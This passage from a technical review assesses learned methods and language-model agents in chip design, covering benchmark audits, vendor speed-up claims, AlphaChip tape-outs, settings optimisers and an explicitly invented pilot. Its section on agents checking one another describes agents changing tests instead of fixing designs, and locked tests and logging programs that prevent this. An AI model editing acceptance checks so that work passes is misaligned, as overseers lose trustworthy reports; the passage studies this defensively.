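They then examined ChipArc's own 448 passing designs and found that at least 31, or about 7%, were wrong. The true number may be higher, because only 216 designs had something to compare them with. One of the wrong designs is a network receiver that flags every valid packet as an error. Another, a stopwatch, failed with 21 of 40 random seeds and had passed the official run by luck. In the three groups of comparisons with the most direct references, 21 of the 71 conclusive results (30%) revealed a wrong design. Those groups contain many bug repairs in large projects, so that rate can't be applied to the whole benchmark.

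The researchers turned the errors they could reproduce into extra tests and rescored the runs.

| CVDP group | Official score | With the extra tests |
|---|---|---|
| 92 problems for agents, average of three runs | 88.7 | 87.3 |
| 302 self-contained problems | 286 | 275 |
| 75 problems inside larger projects | 73 | 64 |

The scores in the last two rows had to fall, because the extra tests came from errors in those runs. ACE-RTL and a third system each lost about one of the 92 problems, and the ranking stayed the same. Weak tests therefore matter more for deciding whether to trust a system's output than for deciding which system is better. They matter most for work in larger projects, where the score fell from 97% to 85%.

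Formal comparison with a reference design is a stricter way to score generated RTL. The VeriThoughts benchmark introduced it for this purpose, according to *Exploring the Agentic Frontier of Verilog Code Generation* (2026). However, it needs a trusted reference, which a team writing a new block does not have.

### Agents that check one another

A common response to unreliable code is to have a second agent review the first one's work. This helps only to the extent that their mistakes are independent. Suppose three reviewers each miss 10% of bugs. If their misses are independent, all three miss one bug in 1,000. If half of each reviewer's misses come from a shared misreading of the specification, all three miss at least 50 in 1,000, and a fourth reviewer barely helps.

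Different agents are likely to make the same mistakes, as Wang (2026) argues in *Between Spark and Silicon*, because they may have similar training data, work from the same mistaken specification or rely on the same flawed test. In the accumulator example, one model might assume that reset takes effect only on a clock edge and write both the module and its test on that assumption. The module would then pass the test even if the assumption were wrong.

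Disagreement between generated designs is more informative than agreement. In the audit that found 26 defective problems, the researchers generated five designs for each problem. On every ambiguous problem, at least two of the five behaved differently from each other. Generating several designs and comparing them formally is therefore an easy way to find gaps in a specification, though agreement doesn't prove that the designs are right.

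Writing a good test can also be harder than repairing a design. In Zhou and colleagues' pilot, three agents all repaired a faulty circuit that converts data from one width to another. Each agent then wrote a test for the same circuit, and the researchers tried the tests on 17 faulty versions. The test from the agent running GPT-5.6 caught all 17, and another agent's test caught one. The third agent's test rejected the correct design. Each agent had only one try at this task, so the ranking means little, but success at repair did not predict success at testing.

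False alarms can do harm, because an agent may respond by "repairing" correct code or changing the test. *RTLReviewBench* reports that language-model reviewers rarely miss bugs but routinely reject correct RTL. *VHDLSuite* (2026) describes a case where one model wrote both a design and its testbench. The design was correct, but the testbench contained a wrong expected value. In the second round, the model only reworded comments. In the third, it corrected the value without changing the design, which then passed all 132 checks.

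A hand calculation confirmed that the edit was right. But if an agent changed a correct test to suit a faulty design, the log would look much the same, showing a failure, a change to the test and a pass. Wang's answer is to treat any change to an acceptance test as a change to the specification, which somebody else must approve. The same applies to the target clock period and to assumptions about inputs, since an agent could otherwise appear to solve a timing problem by slowing the clock.

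People do this too. Bhadra revised ten testbenches to clear the 95% mark, partly by excluding faults as undetectable instead of catching them. After stricter checks, seven of the ten still fell short.

ChipArc applies the rule by having the model propose changes while an ordinary program runs the tests, ranks the result and keeps a change only if the rank improves. The model cannot alter the tests or declare success. The program also logs each decision, and the researchers replayed 866 of them without finding a violation. *CLOSER-Bench* also locks the testbenches and tool scripts, and scores each design on inputs and layout conditions that the agent has not seen.

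Locked tests still catch only faults in the behaviour they exercise. ChipArc's encryption accelerator passed its official tests even though it ignored a new start pulse that arrived just as a calculation finished. The tests always left a gap between calculations, so they never triggered the fault. A formal check of all legal input sequences up to a fixed length found it, and an eight-line change repaired it.

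### What a 50-fold speed-up covers

Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens now sell agents for chip design. Downing (2026), in *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026*, notes that the vendors' claims of autonomy vary and that all the agents still depend on the vendors' older tools. Synopsys reports reaching validated RTL up to 50 times faster in one workflow. Cadence reports productivity gains from its ChipStack agent in selected front-end (pre-layout) tasks.

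"Up to 50" describes the best case, and a typical case could be much lower. The baseline matters, as it does for placers. The same agent would get a different ratio when compared with an engineer writing a block from scratch, an engineer adapting last year's block, or last year's version of the software. The ratio also depends on whether the hours spent writing the specification and reviewing the result are counted. Wang points out that the vendors use different tasks, baselines and standards for accepting a result, so their published figures can't be compared or multiplied together.

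Even an accurate 50 would shorten a project by much less. If a fraction $f$ of the project becomes $s$ times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1 - f) + f/s}$$

| Share of project time | That part 10 times faster | That part 50 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| 30% | 1.37 | 1.42 |
| 60% | 2.17 | 2.43 |

If producing validated RTL takes 30% of a project's schedule, a 50-fold speed-up in that work shortens the project by about 29%, and a tenfold speed-up shortens it by 27%. The share of the schedule that a tool speeds up therefore matters far more than the size of the speed-up. Manufacturing and testing the finished chips also take months, and faster RTL does not shorten them.

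The formula assumes that the other stages take as long as before, but they may slow down. An agent can produce more candidate designs than a team's simulators, software licences and engineers can check, and progress is then limited by how fast the team can check them. Wang proposes measuring the time until a responsible reviewer accepts a change under the original requirements. An agent that writes RTL in minutes would do poorly on that measure if its output took a week to review.

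Industry surveys suggest that checking still often goes wrong. In the 2024 Wilson Research Group study, which Wang cites, 14% of chip projects reported that their first silicon worked and 75% reported running late. These figures are rough because a vendor sponsored the study and the respondents judged their own projects. They also predate the agents of 2026, so they don't measure whether those agents help.

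### Agents that reach a layout

When Zang and colleagues wrote their survey in late 2025, no language-model agent had taken an industrial-grade chip to tape-out without human help. Zhou and colleagues describe a later system, Design Conductor (2026), that went from a short specification as far as a processor layout that met its timing requirements, with no human steps in between.

ChipArc's accelerator is a smaller case with more complete figures. After it passed its tests, the agents spent 119 sessions improving it, which cost $55 in model fees. In each round the agents proposed one change, and the controlling program kept it only if the circuit still passed every check and became smaller or faster. The table gives results at 45 nm.

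| | First version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Area of the logic | 6,867 µm² | 2,223 µm² |
| Clock cycles per calculation | 229 | 59.6 |
| Shortest workable clock period | 20.35 ns | 1.47 ns |
| Energy per calculation | 0.785 nJ | 0.130 nJ |

The gains look enormous because the first version was poor. It did each division within one clock cycle, which an experienced engineer would avoid in a circuit meant to run fast, and replacing that divider was the first improvement the paper lists. Wang, Stoffelen and colleagues state that they compare the result with this naive version, not with an expert's design. A comparison with a hand-optimised accelerator would show how good the final version is.

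The layout is also small, with 1,495 cells, about one-seventieth as many as Ariane. It has no macros, so the agents never had to place large memories or leave room for wires between them. The formal check covers only sequences up to a fixed length, and the 45 nm kit and layout software are open tools, not a factory's own signoff flow. Within those limits, the agents produced a circuit that passed simulation and formal checking and was routed with no design-rule violations.

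## Reading the evidence from production use

ChipArc's accelerator only got as far as a routed layout in open tools, while chip companies' claims concern layouts that went to a factory. Anyone who approves a bad layout for manufacture stands to lose a great deal, which gives the claims some weight. But the companies usually leave out the numbers that an academic paper would have to give.

### What a tape-out establishes

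Before a tape-out, engineers run signoff checks to confirm that the layout obeys the factory's design rules, that its wiring matches the netlist, and that its signals arrive on time across the expected range of temperatures, voltages and manufacturing variation. A tape-out therefore shows that the layout met the design rules and was fast enough according to the factory's own models, and that someone was willing to pay to manufacture it.

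Signoff checks only whether a layout meets set limits, so two layouts of a block can both pass even if one uses 10% more power. In Google's 2021 comparison on five TPU blocks, the human and learned layouts all met the limits for timing and congestion. The factory makes only one layout of each block, so nobody can tell from the finished chip whether the rejected one would have been better.

A tape-out also doesn't show that the method worked unaided. For the production TPU in the 2021 paper, an annealing step followed the learned policy, and engineers can move macros by hand at any point before signoff. A layout with 200 macros could be reported as a success for the learned method whether engineers moved two of them or 80.

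A reader needs to know how many blocks the team tried the learned method on. Using 25 of its layouts in a chip is stronger evidence for the method if the team tried 30 blocks than if it tried 200. The reader also needs to know what the team would have used instead and how it chose between the two. If engineers keep whichever layout turns out better, the learned method can supply many of a chip's layouts without being better on average.

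Suppose a learned placer and a human team are equally good on average, but the difference in wirelength on any one block is random, with a standard deviation of 5%. A company tries both on 40 blocks and keeps the layout with less wire for each. The learned placer wins about 20 blocks, and its layouts on those blocks have 4% less wire on average. The company could truthfully report 20 learned layouts in production that beat its own experts by an average of 4%, although the average difference over all 40 blocks is about zero.

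The company would still be right to use the placer, because choosing the better of the two layouts for each block uses about 2% less wire over the 40 blocks than always using the human one. Production use can therefore be good evidence that a method is worth having as an extra option, but poor evidence that it should replace the existing one.

### Google's account of its own chips

Goldie and colleagues list the chips that contain AlphaChip layouts and that Google is free to disclose:

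| Chip | Date | AlphaChip layouts |
|---|---|---|
| TPU v5e | August 2020 | 10 |
| TPU v5p | September 2021 | 15 |
| Trillium, the sixth-generation TPU | October 2022 | 25 |
| Axion, an Arm-based data-centre processor | March 2024 | 7 |

The dates for the three TPUs are tape-out dates. Goldie and colleagues write that Google "adopted" the layouts for Axion. They add that Google has used the method in other hardware that they cannot yet name. In their 2022 conference slides, Mirhoseini and Goldie also listed Pixel phones and reported that the method had saved weeks of design time. They projected that it would save thousands of engineering hours on every new chip.

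Google's disclosures have since become less specific. In *3 things to know about Ironwood, our latest TPU*, Marini (2025) wrote for Google that AlphaChip had produced "superior layouts" for the last three TPU generations, including Ironwood, the seventh. Marini did not say how many blocks this involved or what the layouts were superior to. Goldie counts four generations in her doctoral dissertation, but the difference may only be that she counts v5e and v5p separately.

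Goldie and colleagues report that, with each TPU generation, the method was used for a larger share of the blocks and its margin over the human experts grew. Google DeepMind puts the average reduction in wirelength, compared with the TPU design team's layouts, at 3.2% for v5e, 4.5% for v5p and 6.2% for Trillium. The rising share would be hard to explain if the TPU team had found the method's layouts troublesome. But Google has not published how many blocks it tried the method on in each generation, how much engineers changed the layouts afterwards, or whether the averages include blocks where the team kept the human layout.

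Choosing which blocks to report could account for gains of about 6%. In the San Diego group's nine cases, the human layouts used between 29% less and 16% more wire than AlphaChip's, so results vary between blocks by much more than that. Google's blind study of 20 blocks is less vulnerable to this problem because it reported losses and ties as well as wins.

The gains for the finished chip are also modest. On the 45 nm BlackParrot, wirelength differed by 30% between Cadence's placer and AlphaChip, while power differed by 3%. If power changed in the same proportion on a TPU, 6.2% less wire would save about 0.6% of its power. That is a crude extrapolation from one block to a very different chip, but a company that runs huge numbers of TPUs would still want such a saving.

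The method in production has changed too. Goldie and colleagues write that Google's production workflow no longer uses starting positions from commercial synthesis, and that they now recommend DREAMPlace for placing the cells. The tape-outs are therefore evidence about the in-house system that Google's engineers developed over several years, while the San Diego studies tested the method as published. Google could be getting good layouts from its system even if an outside team gets mediocre ones from the public code.

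Google's record also concerns a narrow kind of generalisation. Google DeepMind describes pre-training its model on blocks from earlier TPU generations, such as on-chip networks, memory controllers and data transport buffers, before placing the blocks of the current one. New TPUs need these parts again, so the model works on blocks similar to those it trained on. This is a sensible approach, and another company with a steady line of related chips could hope for the same benefit. Axion is a more interesting case because it is a general-purpose processor rather than a TPU, but Google has disclosed only seven layouts for it and has not published what the model trained on beforehand.

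### MediaTek's extension

MediaTek, a Taiwanese designer of phone chips, is the outside adopter that Google names most often. Google DeepMind wrote in a September 2024 post that MediaTek had extended AlphaChip to speed up development of chips such as the Dimensity Flagship 5G, which Samsung uses in phones, while improving power, performance and area. The current version of the post no longer names the chip. It quotes a MediaTek executive who describes extending the technique "in combination with the industry's best practices", so AlphaChip was one of several methods used.

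MediaTek had earlier announced its own placement algorithm, developed with National Taiwan University and the software company Maxeda, and reported that it had already applied the algorithm to Dimensity chips. The algorithm uses reinforcement learning to balance several conflicting goals, including power, chip area and yield (the share of manufactured chips that work), whereas Google's reward adds three rough estimates into one number. The MediaTek paper that Goldie and colleagues cite as an extension of their work is about early floorplanning with blocks whose shapes can change, a different task from placing macros inside a fixed outline.

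MediaTek's work is good evidence that Google's idea was useful to a competent outside team. It is weak evidence of how well Google's released model works on somebody else's design, because MediaTek built something new with its own engineers and partners. There is also no public comparison of MediaTek's layouts with the ones it would otherwise have used.

### The doubt about in-house use

Critics do not dispute that AlphaChip layouts are in TPUs. In *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, Markov suggests that Google may be "dog-fooding" (using its own product) on less critical blocks.

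Goldie and colleagues call the suggestion absurd. They argue that the TPU is a multi-billion-dollar project at the centre of Google's cloud business, and that Google cares far more about the TPU's efficiency than about a research paper. They add in a footnote that they had to work "for a long time" before the TPU team trusted their layouts, even after AlphaChip was beating human experts on the metrics, because the team could not take unnecessary risks.

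Google's incentives are a good reason to doubt that it put clearly inferior layouts into its main AI chip. The footnote strengthens this argument, since a sceptical internal customer is a better judge than the method's inventors. But neither point shows that the layouts beat the best alternative. A chip team under time pressure would reasonably accept a layout that is as good as the human one and arrives weeks earlier, and it might accept a slightly worse one on a block with timing to spare. Markov's suggestion about less critical blocks also remains open, because Google hasn't published which blocks it used the method on.

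Results from outside Google don't settle the matter either. In Communications of the ACM's *Updates Spark Uproar*, Madden estimated from the San Diego group's results that Google's method used 35% more wire than RePlAce, averaged over 18 designs. Cheng and colleagues later found a smaller gap with a better-trained model; RePlAce used about 9% less wire on average over nine cases. Markov notes that no reinforcement-learning method finished in the top five of an open research contest in 2023. These results are compatible with Google's method having contributed 50 layouts to three TPUs, since a layout with extra wire can pass signoff if the block has room for it.

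### Optimisers that search tool settings

Synopsys's DSO.ai (short for design space optimisation) and Cadence's Cerebrus have the most reported tape-outs of any learned methods. They adjust the settings of the vendors' existing layout tools and do not place anything themselves.

A layout tool has many settings, such as how tightly to pack the cells, how to balance timing against power, and how much effort to spend at each stage. Just 20 settings with three choices each give $3^{20}$, or about 3.5 billion, combinations. Engineers traditionally pick a few combinations from experience, run the flow, read the reports and adjust. An optimiser automates this loop by launching a batch of runs with different settings, scoring each on the power, timing and area the tool reports, and using the scores to choose the next batch. Reinforcement learning is one way to make that choice, and some of what the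 software learns on one project can carry over to the next.

This approach avoids two problems with learned placers. The score comes from running the real flow, so the optimiser doesn't depend on a proxy metric of uncertain value. It also searches again on each new design, so it can do a reasonable job even if nothing it learned earlier applies. The drawback is computing time. A 7 nm MemPool Group takes 24 to 33 hours to lay out, so 100 runs would take 2,400 to 3,300 machine-hours. On 25 machines that is four to five and a half days, and each machine may need its own tool licence.

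The tape-out counts come from the vendor. Synopsys launched DSO.ai in 2020 and announced the tool's first 100 commercial tape-outs in February 2023 (Synopsys, 2023). Quartr's *Synopsys (SNPS) Rosenblatt's 4th Annual Technology Summit* (2026), an automated summary of an investor talk, reports over 400. The summary is from February 2026, but the talk may be older, so the current total could be much higher.

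When its AI design tool reached 100 commercial tape-outs, Synopsys reported productivity gains of more than three times and up to 25% lower total power, according to Semiconductor Digest. Among the customers it named, STMicroelectronics reported the threefold gain for exploring design options, which is only part of a project. SK hynix reported 15% less cell area and a 5% smaller die in one project. The two figures are consistent if the cells in question covered about a third of the die, and the reduction in die size is the one that affects manufacturing cost. Cadence claimed up to ten times the productivity and up to 20% better power, performance and area (PPA) when it launched Cerebrus in 2021.

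Repeat use by paying customers is in one respect better evidence than Google's use of its own method, because SK hynix has no research paper about DSO.ai to defend. But customers have other reasons to praise a tool in a press release, including their relationship with a supplier they can't easily replace. A tape-out count also doesn't distinguish a chip where the optimiser tuned every block from one where it tuned a single block, and it excludes projects where engineers discarded the optimiser's results.

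The most important missing number is the baseline, because "up to 25%" could describe a project where the starting settings were poor. Trying many settings also helps even if the software learns nothing. If power varies between randomly chosen settings with a standard deviation of 1%, the best of ten runs will use about 1.5% less power than the average run, and the best of 100 about 2.5% less. A fair test of the learning would therefore compare DSO.ai with a random search that gets the same number of runs. To test its value, the comparison should be with an expert who gets the same number of days.

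Independent measurements of either product are hard to find, and a likely reason is that the vendors restrict the publication of benchmarks. The nearest open equivalent, NVIDIA's AutoDMP, reduced wirelength on ariane133 but worsened timing. That result can't be applied to the commercial products, which score their runs differently, but it shows that a settings search improves what it is scored on. A buyer should therefore check what the optimiser was set to optimise in any published success.

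### Learned methods with output that engineers can check

Some learned methods have entered production with much less controversy. Their answers are hard to find but comparatively easy to check, so engineers don't have to trust the model.

NVIDIA's learned adders are the clearest example. To add two numbers, a circuit must work out whether each bit position receives a carry from the positions below it. Each position $i$ has a pair of signals. $G_i$ is 1 if the position generates a carry by itself, and $P_i$ is 1 if it passes on a carry from below. The circuit combines a pair with the pair below it by the rule

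$$(G, P) \circ (G', P') = (G \lor (P \land G'),\; P \land P')$$

The result doesn't depend on where the brackets go. For four bits, a designer can compute $((3 \circ 2) \circ 1) \circ 0$, which takes three sequential steps, or $(3 \circ 2) \circ (1 \circ 0)$, which takes two because the two bracketed operations can run at the same time. For 64 bits, there are an enormous number of arrangements, which differ in area and speed.

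In *PrefixRL* (2021), Roy, Raiman and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a reinforcement-learning agent to add and remove these combining steps, then ran synthesis on each arrangement to measure its area and delay. Their best 64-bit adder was 25% smaller than a commercial tool's at the same delay. In 2022 NVIDIA reported that its Hopper GPU architecture contained nearly 13,000 instances of circuits designed this way.

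Every legal arrangement adds correctly, so the agent can produce a large or slow adder but not a wrong one. Engineers can confirm this with formal checking, whereas exhaustively simulating a 64-bit adder would need $2^{128}$ input pairs. Synthesising one adder is quick, so its quality is also easy to measure. Generalisation hardly matters because an adder does the same job in every block. NVIDIA could justify using over 32,000 GPU-hours to train the 64-bit agent because it could reuse the results thousands of times. A new cell library would probably require another search.

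Variation analysis is an older example. No two transistors on a chip are exactly alike, and a memory repeats the same small cell millions of times. In a memory of 100 million cells, a failure rate of one in a billion per cell would leave about one chip in ten with a bad cell. An engineer using random simulation to estimate that rate would need about a billion runs to see a single failure, which would take 32 years at one second per run.

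Solido, a tool now owned by Siemens, uses a learned model to shorten this. The program generates a very large number of random variations, simulates a small sample, and trains a model to rank the rest from worst to best. It then runs the circuit simulator on the cases ranked worst. Ten thousand runs take under three hours. The engineer can tell that the ranking is sound if the simulated results get steadily better down the list, and that the model is unreliable if they jump about. The simulator confirms every reported failure, but the program might never simulate a group of failures that the model ranked as safe.

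Mask correction works in a similar way. The features on a modern chip are smaller than the wavelength of the light that most factories use to print them, so the printed shapes blur. Software compensates by distorting the shapes on the mask, the stencil for the light. It simulates the printed image, measures how far each edge is from its target, moves the edges on the mask and repeats. A learned model can predict a nearly finished mask to start from. In 2024 NVIDIA reported that using a generative model for this first step doubled the speed of the process. Conventional physical methods still produced the final mask, so a bad prediction adds rounds of simulation but does not reach the factory.

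A macro placement is harder to check, as the table shows.

| Learned method | What checks the output | Result of a bad output |
|---|---|---|
| Macro placement | The rest of the flow, and a rival layout for comparison | Lost hours or days, or an acceptable but mediocre block |
| Search of tool settings | The layout tool's own reports | Lost machine time |
| Adder design | Formal proof and synthesis | The team keeps the standard adder |
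| Variation analysis | Circuit simulation of the worst cases | More simulation, or a missed failure |
| Mask correction | Simulation of the printed image | More rounds of correction |

### What adoption required

In all these cases, the learned method feeds into software that engineers already trusted. Google's method chooses macro positions and passes the design to a commercial tool, and the settings optimisers run their vendors' standard flows. No company mentioned here has reported loosening its signoff checks for a learned method. These slow checks limit how much time a learned method can save, but they also let a team try one before settling whether the model is reliable.

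Having a fallback also makes these tools less risky to use. The TPU design team could lay out any block itself, and a DSO.ai customer can return to the settings it used on its last chip. A start-up that relied on a learned placer because it had no layout engineers would be taking a much larger risk than Google did, even with the same software.

Google and MediaTek also had their own data and designs. Google trained its model on earlier TPUs, and few companies produce enough related blocks to do the same. A company that lays out two unrelated blocks a year would have to depend on Google's released model, which produced longer wirelength than Cadence's placer in the San Diego tests. Settings optimisers suit such a company better because they use computing time instead of training data.

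One AlphaChip run cost about $2,100 in computing in the San Diego study. That cost becomes an obstacle only when a team has dozens of blocks and changes the netlist every few days, because each change may require another run. For methods that launch many flows at once, the number of tool licences can be a tighter limit than computing cost.

Engineering support is the easiest condition to overlook, because it doesn't appear in the published code. In its post, Google DeepMind thanks five engineers by name for their continued efforts to get the method into production, and Goldie and colleagues describe the slow work of winning the TPU team's trust. MediaTek brought in a university and a software company. An outside team that downloads Circuit Training gets none of this, which may partly explain why Google's experience differs from everyone else's. A commercial licence normally includes support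 engineers, which is one reason a chip company might prefer a vendor's optimiser to a free placer of equal quality.

### Agents and partnerships in 2026

The vendors are now selling language-model agents that operate the same tools. At the Design Automation Conference in July 2026, Synopsys (2026) announced autonomous workflows developed with Microsoft, including one that finds the causes of verification failures, and described them as "available for evaluation". Synopsys (2026) also showed long-running agents for verification and thermal simulation, built with NVIDIA, at the conference. The NVIDIA announcement includes an 18-fold speed-up of a circuit simulator, but that comes from running the simulator on GPUs, so it isn't evidence of what the agents can do.

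Synopsys followed with Autopilot, a platform for running and supervising such agents, on 28 September. *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* (Downing, 2026) describes seven specialised agents that work alongside a customer's own models and data. *Synopsys Expands Agentic AI Across Semiconductor Design With AgentEngineer and Autopilot* (Design & Reuse) reports more than 50 customer engagements under way, with general availability planned for the end of 2026. An "engagement" can be anything from a short trial to daily use, so the number can't be compared with a count of tape-outs.

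Design & Reuse's *Synopsys Powers Autonomous Engineering with a Broad Portfolio of Long-Horizon Agents* reports the vendor's own results: verification up to 50 times faster, coverage up to 20% higher and productivity up to 30% higher. The productivity figure is the most useful for planning. If it describes a team's whole output, it is equivalent to a 50-fold speed-up on about 24% of the work. A Synopsys executive describes the platform in the announcement as "built on trusted EDA and simulation and analysis engines", the same pattern as in the earlier adoptions.

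The agents do not yet replace engineers. Prith Banerjee, Synopsys's senior vice president of innovation, said in SiliconANGLE's *Chip design complexity drives Synopsys* (2026) that they "work with human engineers", and named AMD as a user. Futurum Group's *Synopsys, Cadence, and Siemens Take Agentic Chip Design Autonomous at DAC* identifies NVIDIA and AMD as the lead customers for this generation of tools. Both are demanding users with a lot to lose from a faulty chip. But NVIDIA also supplies the models and computing platform that Synopsys's agents run on, so its endorsement also promotes its own products.

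Public figures on how many teams use these agents come mostly from the vendors, and user counts can mislead. Quartr's summary mentions several hundred people testing generative AI tools in Synopsys's internal pilots, but they include sales and marketing staff. A survey asking design teams what share of their blocks went through a learned method, and how often they discarded the result, would be more useful than another tape-out count.

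On 30 September 2026, Synopsys (2026) and OpenAI announced a multi-year agreement to develop GPT-Synopsys, a language model specialised in operating Synopsys's tools. According to Design & Reuse's *OpenAI and Synopsys Announce GPT-Synopsys*, OpenAI will license the tools to develop the model, and the two companies will share the revenue. An engineer will set a goal, such as meeting a timing target, and agents will run the tools, read the results and make changes until they have something for the engineer to review. Customers will buy computing power, the model and tool licences as one package that runs on OpenAI's servers. The companies reported early work with leading chip makers but no results.

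The agreement deals with several of the conditions above. Established tools check each attempt, an engineer reviews the outcome, and the package includes computing power and licences. A customer may still need its factory's permission to send process data to OpenAI's servers, because design kits are confidential.

Generalisation matters more for GPT-Synopsys than it did for AlphaChip, which had trained on earlier TPUs before it placed a new one. OpenAI and Synopsys promise not to train GPT-Synopsys on customers' data, a condition chip companies will insist on. Each customer's design will therefore be new to the model, which will have only the information the customer supplies during the job. Its developers will have to show that skills learned on other designs carry over, and the companies have not disclosed which designs they will use for training or testing.

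## Running a pilot before adopting a method

A company considering a learned method can test it on its own designs with its own tools and process design kit, which no outside study can do. In the talk *Going with the Flow*, Groeneveld (2010), chief technologist of the EDA company Magma, said that a new drug has to pass large placebo-controlled trials, whereas a new step in a layout flow typically gets a few small test cases and a trial with willing customers before release.

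IBM has published some of the most detailed accounts of a chip company testing a learned method. Its program SynTunSys searches for good settings for the company's synthesis and placement tools. Ziegler, Reddy and Franch report in *Design Flow Parameter Optimization with Multi-Phase Positive Nondeterministic Tuning* that IBM has used SynTunSys on all its server processors for over ten years. The IBM results below are real, but the company piloting a learned macro placer to save power is invented, as are its figures.

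### Writing the acceptance rule

Before anyone runs the placer, the company decides what result would justify adoption and records it in what Wang calls an acceptance contract. The contract lists the requirements, the assumptions about the design's surroundings, physical constraints such as the clock period, the checks every result must pass, and who may approve changes. Any change to the contract starts a new pilot.

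The company's rule has three parts:

- The measure is the average power saving per block at signoff. The placer becomes the default if the whole 95% confidence interval is above 1%. The company drops it if the whole interval is below 1%, and otherwise keeps it on trial.
- Crashes, timeouts and layouts that fail signoff all count as failures. More than one failed block rules out adoption, whatever the average.
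- Area and timing may not get worse by more than margins fixed in advance.

The third part follows Groeneveld's advice to look for side effects, since a layout step that improves one quantity usually costs something elsewhere.

The 1% threshold comes from the cost of using the placer for a year:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Licences | $400,000 |
| Computing (40 blocks, 10 runs each, $2,100 a run) | $840,000 |
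| Connecting the placer to the existing flow | $300,000 |
| One engineer to support it | $300,000 |
| Retraining for a new node and for a major tool release | $200,000 |
| Total | $2,040,000 |

The price per run is what AlphaChip cost on one block in the San Diego study. Suppose the blocks in each chip use 500 W, and the company runs 200,000 chips for three years at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. A 1% power saving is 5 W per chip, or 1 MW in total. That is worth about $2.1 million over the three years, and a smaller saving wouldn't cover the cost of the placer.

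Wang recommends reporting costs both with and without setup. Without the $300,000 for integration, the break-even saving on a second project is about 0.8%. But a company may have to repeat integration work whenever the surrounding flow changes, so treating it as a one-off may be too optimistic.

### Choosing the blocks and matching the effort

Finished projects are a good source of test blocks because their netlists and constraints already exist. The company leaves out any blocks that were used to train the placer or to choose the current flow's settings, then samples at random from the rest so that nobody can pick favourable cases.

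The blocks in a pilot should resemble those the method will be used on. *Scalable Auto-Tuning of Synthesis Parameters for Optimizing High-Performance Processors* (Ziegler, Liu and Carloni, 2016) used 12 blocks with between 1,000 and 110,000 gates, and their average of 31,000 matched that of the whole processor. Ziegler, Reddy and Franch chose five blocks that all had trouble meeting timing. Hard blocks show what a tool can do where engineers most need help, but they are a poor guide to the average gain across a chip.

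Both flows then get the same netlists, constraints, tool versions and machine time. Wang adds that the comparison should account for licences and human attention.

The current flow can use its extra machine time to run repeatedly with tiny changes to the input and keep the best layout. *Methodology From Chaos in IC Implementation* (Jeong and Kahng, 2010) showed that, in 65 nm layouts, small adjustments to the timing and floorplan settings changed worst negative slack (WNS) by up to 190 ps, and filling the floorplan 1% more changed cell area by up to 16.4%.

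IBM applied this idea by running its default settings 150 times, about as many runs as it gave its tuning programs. The table shows the combined results for the five difficult blocks.

| Method | Worst slack between registers (ps) | Power (arbitrary units) |
|---|---|---|
| Default settings, tool in its repeatable mode | −333 | 209 |
| Default settings, 150 runs | −257 | 206 |
| SynTunSys | −64 | 189 |

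Repetition alone achieved about 28% of SynTunSys's improvement in slack and 15% of its improvement in power. These shares are approximate because the repeatable mode may differ from the normal one in other ways. A pilot that compared 150 tuned runs with one default run would include the gains from repetition in the tuner's measured improvement.

The company should also test how well the placer works when its own engineers use it. Kwon, Ziegler and Carloni (2019), in *A Learning-Based Recommender System for Autotuning Design Flows of Industrial High-Performance Processors*, compared several ways of choosing settings for five 14 nm blocks. The design experts' settings gave a total negative slack of −89.7 ns, and an automatic search gave −126.8 ns. Adding a learned model's recommendations to the experts' settings gave the best result, −19.7 ns, which a test comparing only the experts with the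 automatic search would have missed. But the combined method had 30 attempts per block, while the experts' settings were a single configuration, so some of the gain may come from the extra attempts.

### Measuring at signoff with separate judges

The layout tool's own timing report is not enough to judge a pilot. Jeong and Kahng made eight layouts of an encryption core with a 2 ns clock. The layout tool reported that all eight met timing, but a separate signoff tool showed them missing it by 81 to 449 ps. The one the layout tool rated best missed by 249 ps. Much of the discrepancy came from the layout tool underestimating the wires' capacitance by 18.6%. These tools are old, and a consistent error like this can be corrected for, but a company can easily check whether its current tools agree.

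Earlier measurements are still useful for discarding poor candidates. Ziegler, Liu and Carloni measured their 12 blocks before routing, and Kwon and colleagues say such early figures typically track the final ones well in IBM's flow.

One group runs the placer, and another controls the constraints, the measuring scripts and the final checks. The first group can read the scripts but not edit them. If engineers must rank layouts by eye, they should not know which flow produced each one, as in Google's blind study. Both layouts should get the same hours of manual repair, because a team that wants the new placer to succeed may otherwise spend longer repairing its layouts.

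The judges also need tests that the proposers haven't seen. *AI-Assisted Design of a Post-Quantum Cryptographic Accelerator* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a digital-signature circuit built on a programmable chip with a language-model agent. The circuit tries candidate signatures until one passes a size check. It passed the full set of standard fixed tests, even though the check sometimes finished before the last values had arrived from memory. The error appeared only on the fifth try for certain messages, a case the fixed tests never reached. The team found it by comparing the circuit with a reference program on random messages, then repaired it and ran more than 300,000 signings without a mismatch.

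### A worked example with 12 blocks

The invented company runs both flows on 12 blocks. The table gives the percentage of power that the placer saved on each block, and the block's share of the 12 blocks' total power.

| Block | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J | K | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saved (%) | 4.8 | 4.4 | 3.9 | 3.4 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 0.6 | −0.4 | −1.6 | −2.7 |
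| Share (%) | 4 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 9 | 10 | 7 | 30 |

The mean saving is 1.8%, and the standard deviation (SD) of the differences is 2.4%. Comparing the two flows on the same block removes the large differences in power between blocks. The 95% interval is

$$1.8 \pm 2.20 \times \frac{2.4}{\sqrt{12}} = 1.8 \pm 1.5$$

or about 0.3% to 3.3%. The factor 2.20 comes from the t-distribution for 12 pairs.

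The interval excludes zero, so the placer probably saves power. But the interval includes 1%, so under the company's rule the placer stays on trial. If the true saving were exactly 1%, a pilot of this size would still show a saving of 1.8% or more about one time in seven.

The width of the interval shrinks with the square root of the number of blocks, so halving it takes about four times as many, or 48. With the same mean and SD, 48 blocks would give an interval of 1.1% to 2.5%, which would pass. (Strictly, about 41 blocks would halve the width, because the factor 2.20 also falls as the sample grows.)

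Running the same 12 blocks more times would help much less than adding new ones, because most of the spread comes from real differences between blocks. If each flow's power varies by an SD of 1% from run to run, averaging four runs of each flow would narrow the interval only to about 0.5% to 3.1%. The company should also decide in advance whether and when to add blocks. Checking the result after every new block and stopping as soon as it passes makes a pass by chance more likely.

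### The blocks that got worse

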